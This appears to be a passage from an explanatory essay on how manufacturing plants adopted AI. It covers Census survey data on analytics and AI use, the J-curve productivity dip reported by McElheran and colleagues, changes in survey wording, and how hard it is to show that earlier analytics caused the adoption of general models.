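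Factories have millions of robots, but their records are of limited use for training a general model, which requires varied data, including mistakes and recoveries. After the first few hundred welds, a model learns almost nothing from another identical one. A programmed robot's records also contain no instructions in words to connect with its movements.

This could change as factories start using more flexible robots. The start-up Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 11 months. If developers train later models on records from such work, factories will have a technical link to general robotics. That link would come from general robots, not from the older business of predicting failures and inspecting parts.

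### What plants had before they adopted AI

Factory analytics may still have helped companies to adopt newer kinds of AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, use a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. The same team gives more detail in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). In 2021 the plants used the following technologies:

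| Technology | Plants with any use | Average reliance on it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records | 91% | 64% |
| Descriptive statistics, such as charts and dashboards | 73% | 52% |
| Predictive analytics | Nearly 65% | 30% |
| AI | About 23% | 8% |

Plants that relied more on predictive analytics and cloud computing also used more AI. A plant one standard deviation above average in predictive analytics was typically 0.39 standard deviations above average in AI, after the researchers allowed for differences such as size and industry. Reliance on a plant's own computers and servers had no clear link to AI use, and plants that relied more on descriptive statistics used slightly less AI. Managers most often named cost as a barrier to AI (43%), followed by the difficulty of finding a use for it (28%).

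This pattern is consistent with firms moving from one technology to another, but both are kinds of narrow analytics. The survey defined AI as a system that can learn about its environment and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, that meant uses such as machine vision and equipment maintenance. The survey also collected data on all the technologies at the same time, so it can't show which one a given plant adopted first.

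### A loss of productivity before the gains

Many plants did worse at first after adopting AI, a pattern McElheran's team calls a J-curve because productivity falls before it rises. They estimated the fall in three ways, each time for a plant or firm with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Data | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Between plants, allowing for many known differences | 2021 survey | −1.33% |
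| Using whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise | 2021 survey | About −44% |
| Within the same firm over time | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. The first estimate could be wrong if AI users differ in ways the survey doesn't measure. For the second, the researchers looked for something that affects productivity only through AI use, and chose whether a plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants used about 8% more AI if their managers hadn't named this barrier.

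The 44% figure applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise and would not have done so otherwise, about 3% of the sample. The method also magnifies small differences. If 8% means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the two groups differed in productivity by only about 5%, and the calculation scales this up to a full standard deviation. Managers answered both questions in the same survey, so using AI may have changed their view of their plant's expertise. McElheran's team ran several checks that support the method, but such checks can't prove it right.

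An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve in its abstract, but the December 2025 version says the researchers are not trying to derive definitive causal estimates. All three methods still point to an early loss, and the two smaller figures are more plausible for a typical adopter.

Other changes in the plants help explain the loss. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. The losses were largest in plants at least 25 years old, which also dropped some useful management practices, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the older plants' loss. For example, a factory might install software that predicts faults in place of a whiteboard where workers reported problems, and lose what the workers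 knew.

The later gains were modest. Firms that used more AI in 2017 had about 0.8% higher employment growth over the next four years, when employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2% more. These figures cover only firms that survived until 2021, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. The researchers also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

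The plants behind the 44% estimate were 60% less likely than average to have highly digital records, which supports the idea that earlier digital work makes AI pay off sooner. McElheran and colleagues suggest that these plants had too little good data to train their systems. That explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it by giving some of the plants better records.

### From analytics to general models

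Later Census surveys also cover general models, but a change in wording makes their results easy to misread. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and about 18% said yes at the start of 2026. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write emails could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Neither figure is comparable with the 23% from 2021, which covers manufacturing plants instead of firms of every kind and includes machine vision and other AI in equipment.

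It is harder to show that experience with analytics caused firms to adopt general models or to gain more from them. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes some of the obstacles. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, early adopters may be the firms with the most to gain, and generative AI has spread so widely that there is no unaffected group of firms left for comparison.

A simple comparison of firms with and without analytics can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 well-managed firms use analytics, as do 20 of 100 badly managed ones. Suppose also that 40% of the well-managed firms and 10% of the badly managed ones adopt a general model, whether or not they have used analytics. Then 34 of the 100 analytics users adopt it (32 + 2), compared with 16 of the 100 firms without analytics (8 + 8). Analytics users are about twice as likely to adopt the model, even though analytics had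 no effect on adoption.

Some effect is still likely, because usable records and staff who can test a model should help with any kind of AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them a GPT-based assistant. The assistant had learned from the company's earlier support conversations, and the workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour. So the company's old records were useful to a general model, but the study covered one company and didn't compare it with companies without such records.

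General models also require less preparation for many everyday jobs. A mechanic can photograph a broken valve and ask a chatbot about it, even if the plant has never used predictive analytics. McElheran and colleagues mention that employees often use language models without their managers' knowledge, which requires no company data system. Any link between adopting predictive analytics and adopting general models is probably weak for this kind of use and stronger when a firm wants an AI agent to work with its own records.

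A better test would compare similar firms that differ in their use of analytics for a reason unrelated to how well they are run. For instance, a regional government might have subsidised predictive maintenance in 2018 for plants in its region. If those plants were using general models more productively in 2026 than similar plants just across the regional border, the earlier analytics would be a likely cause.
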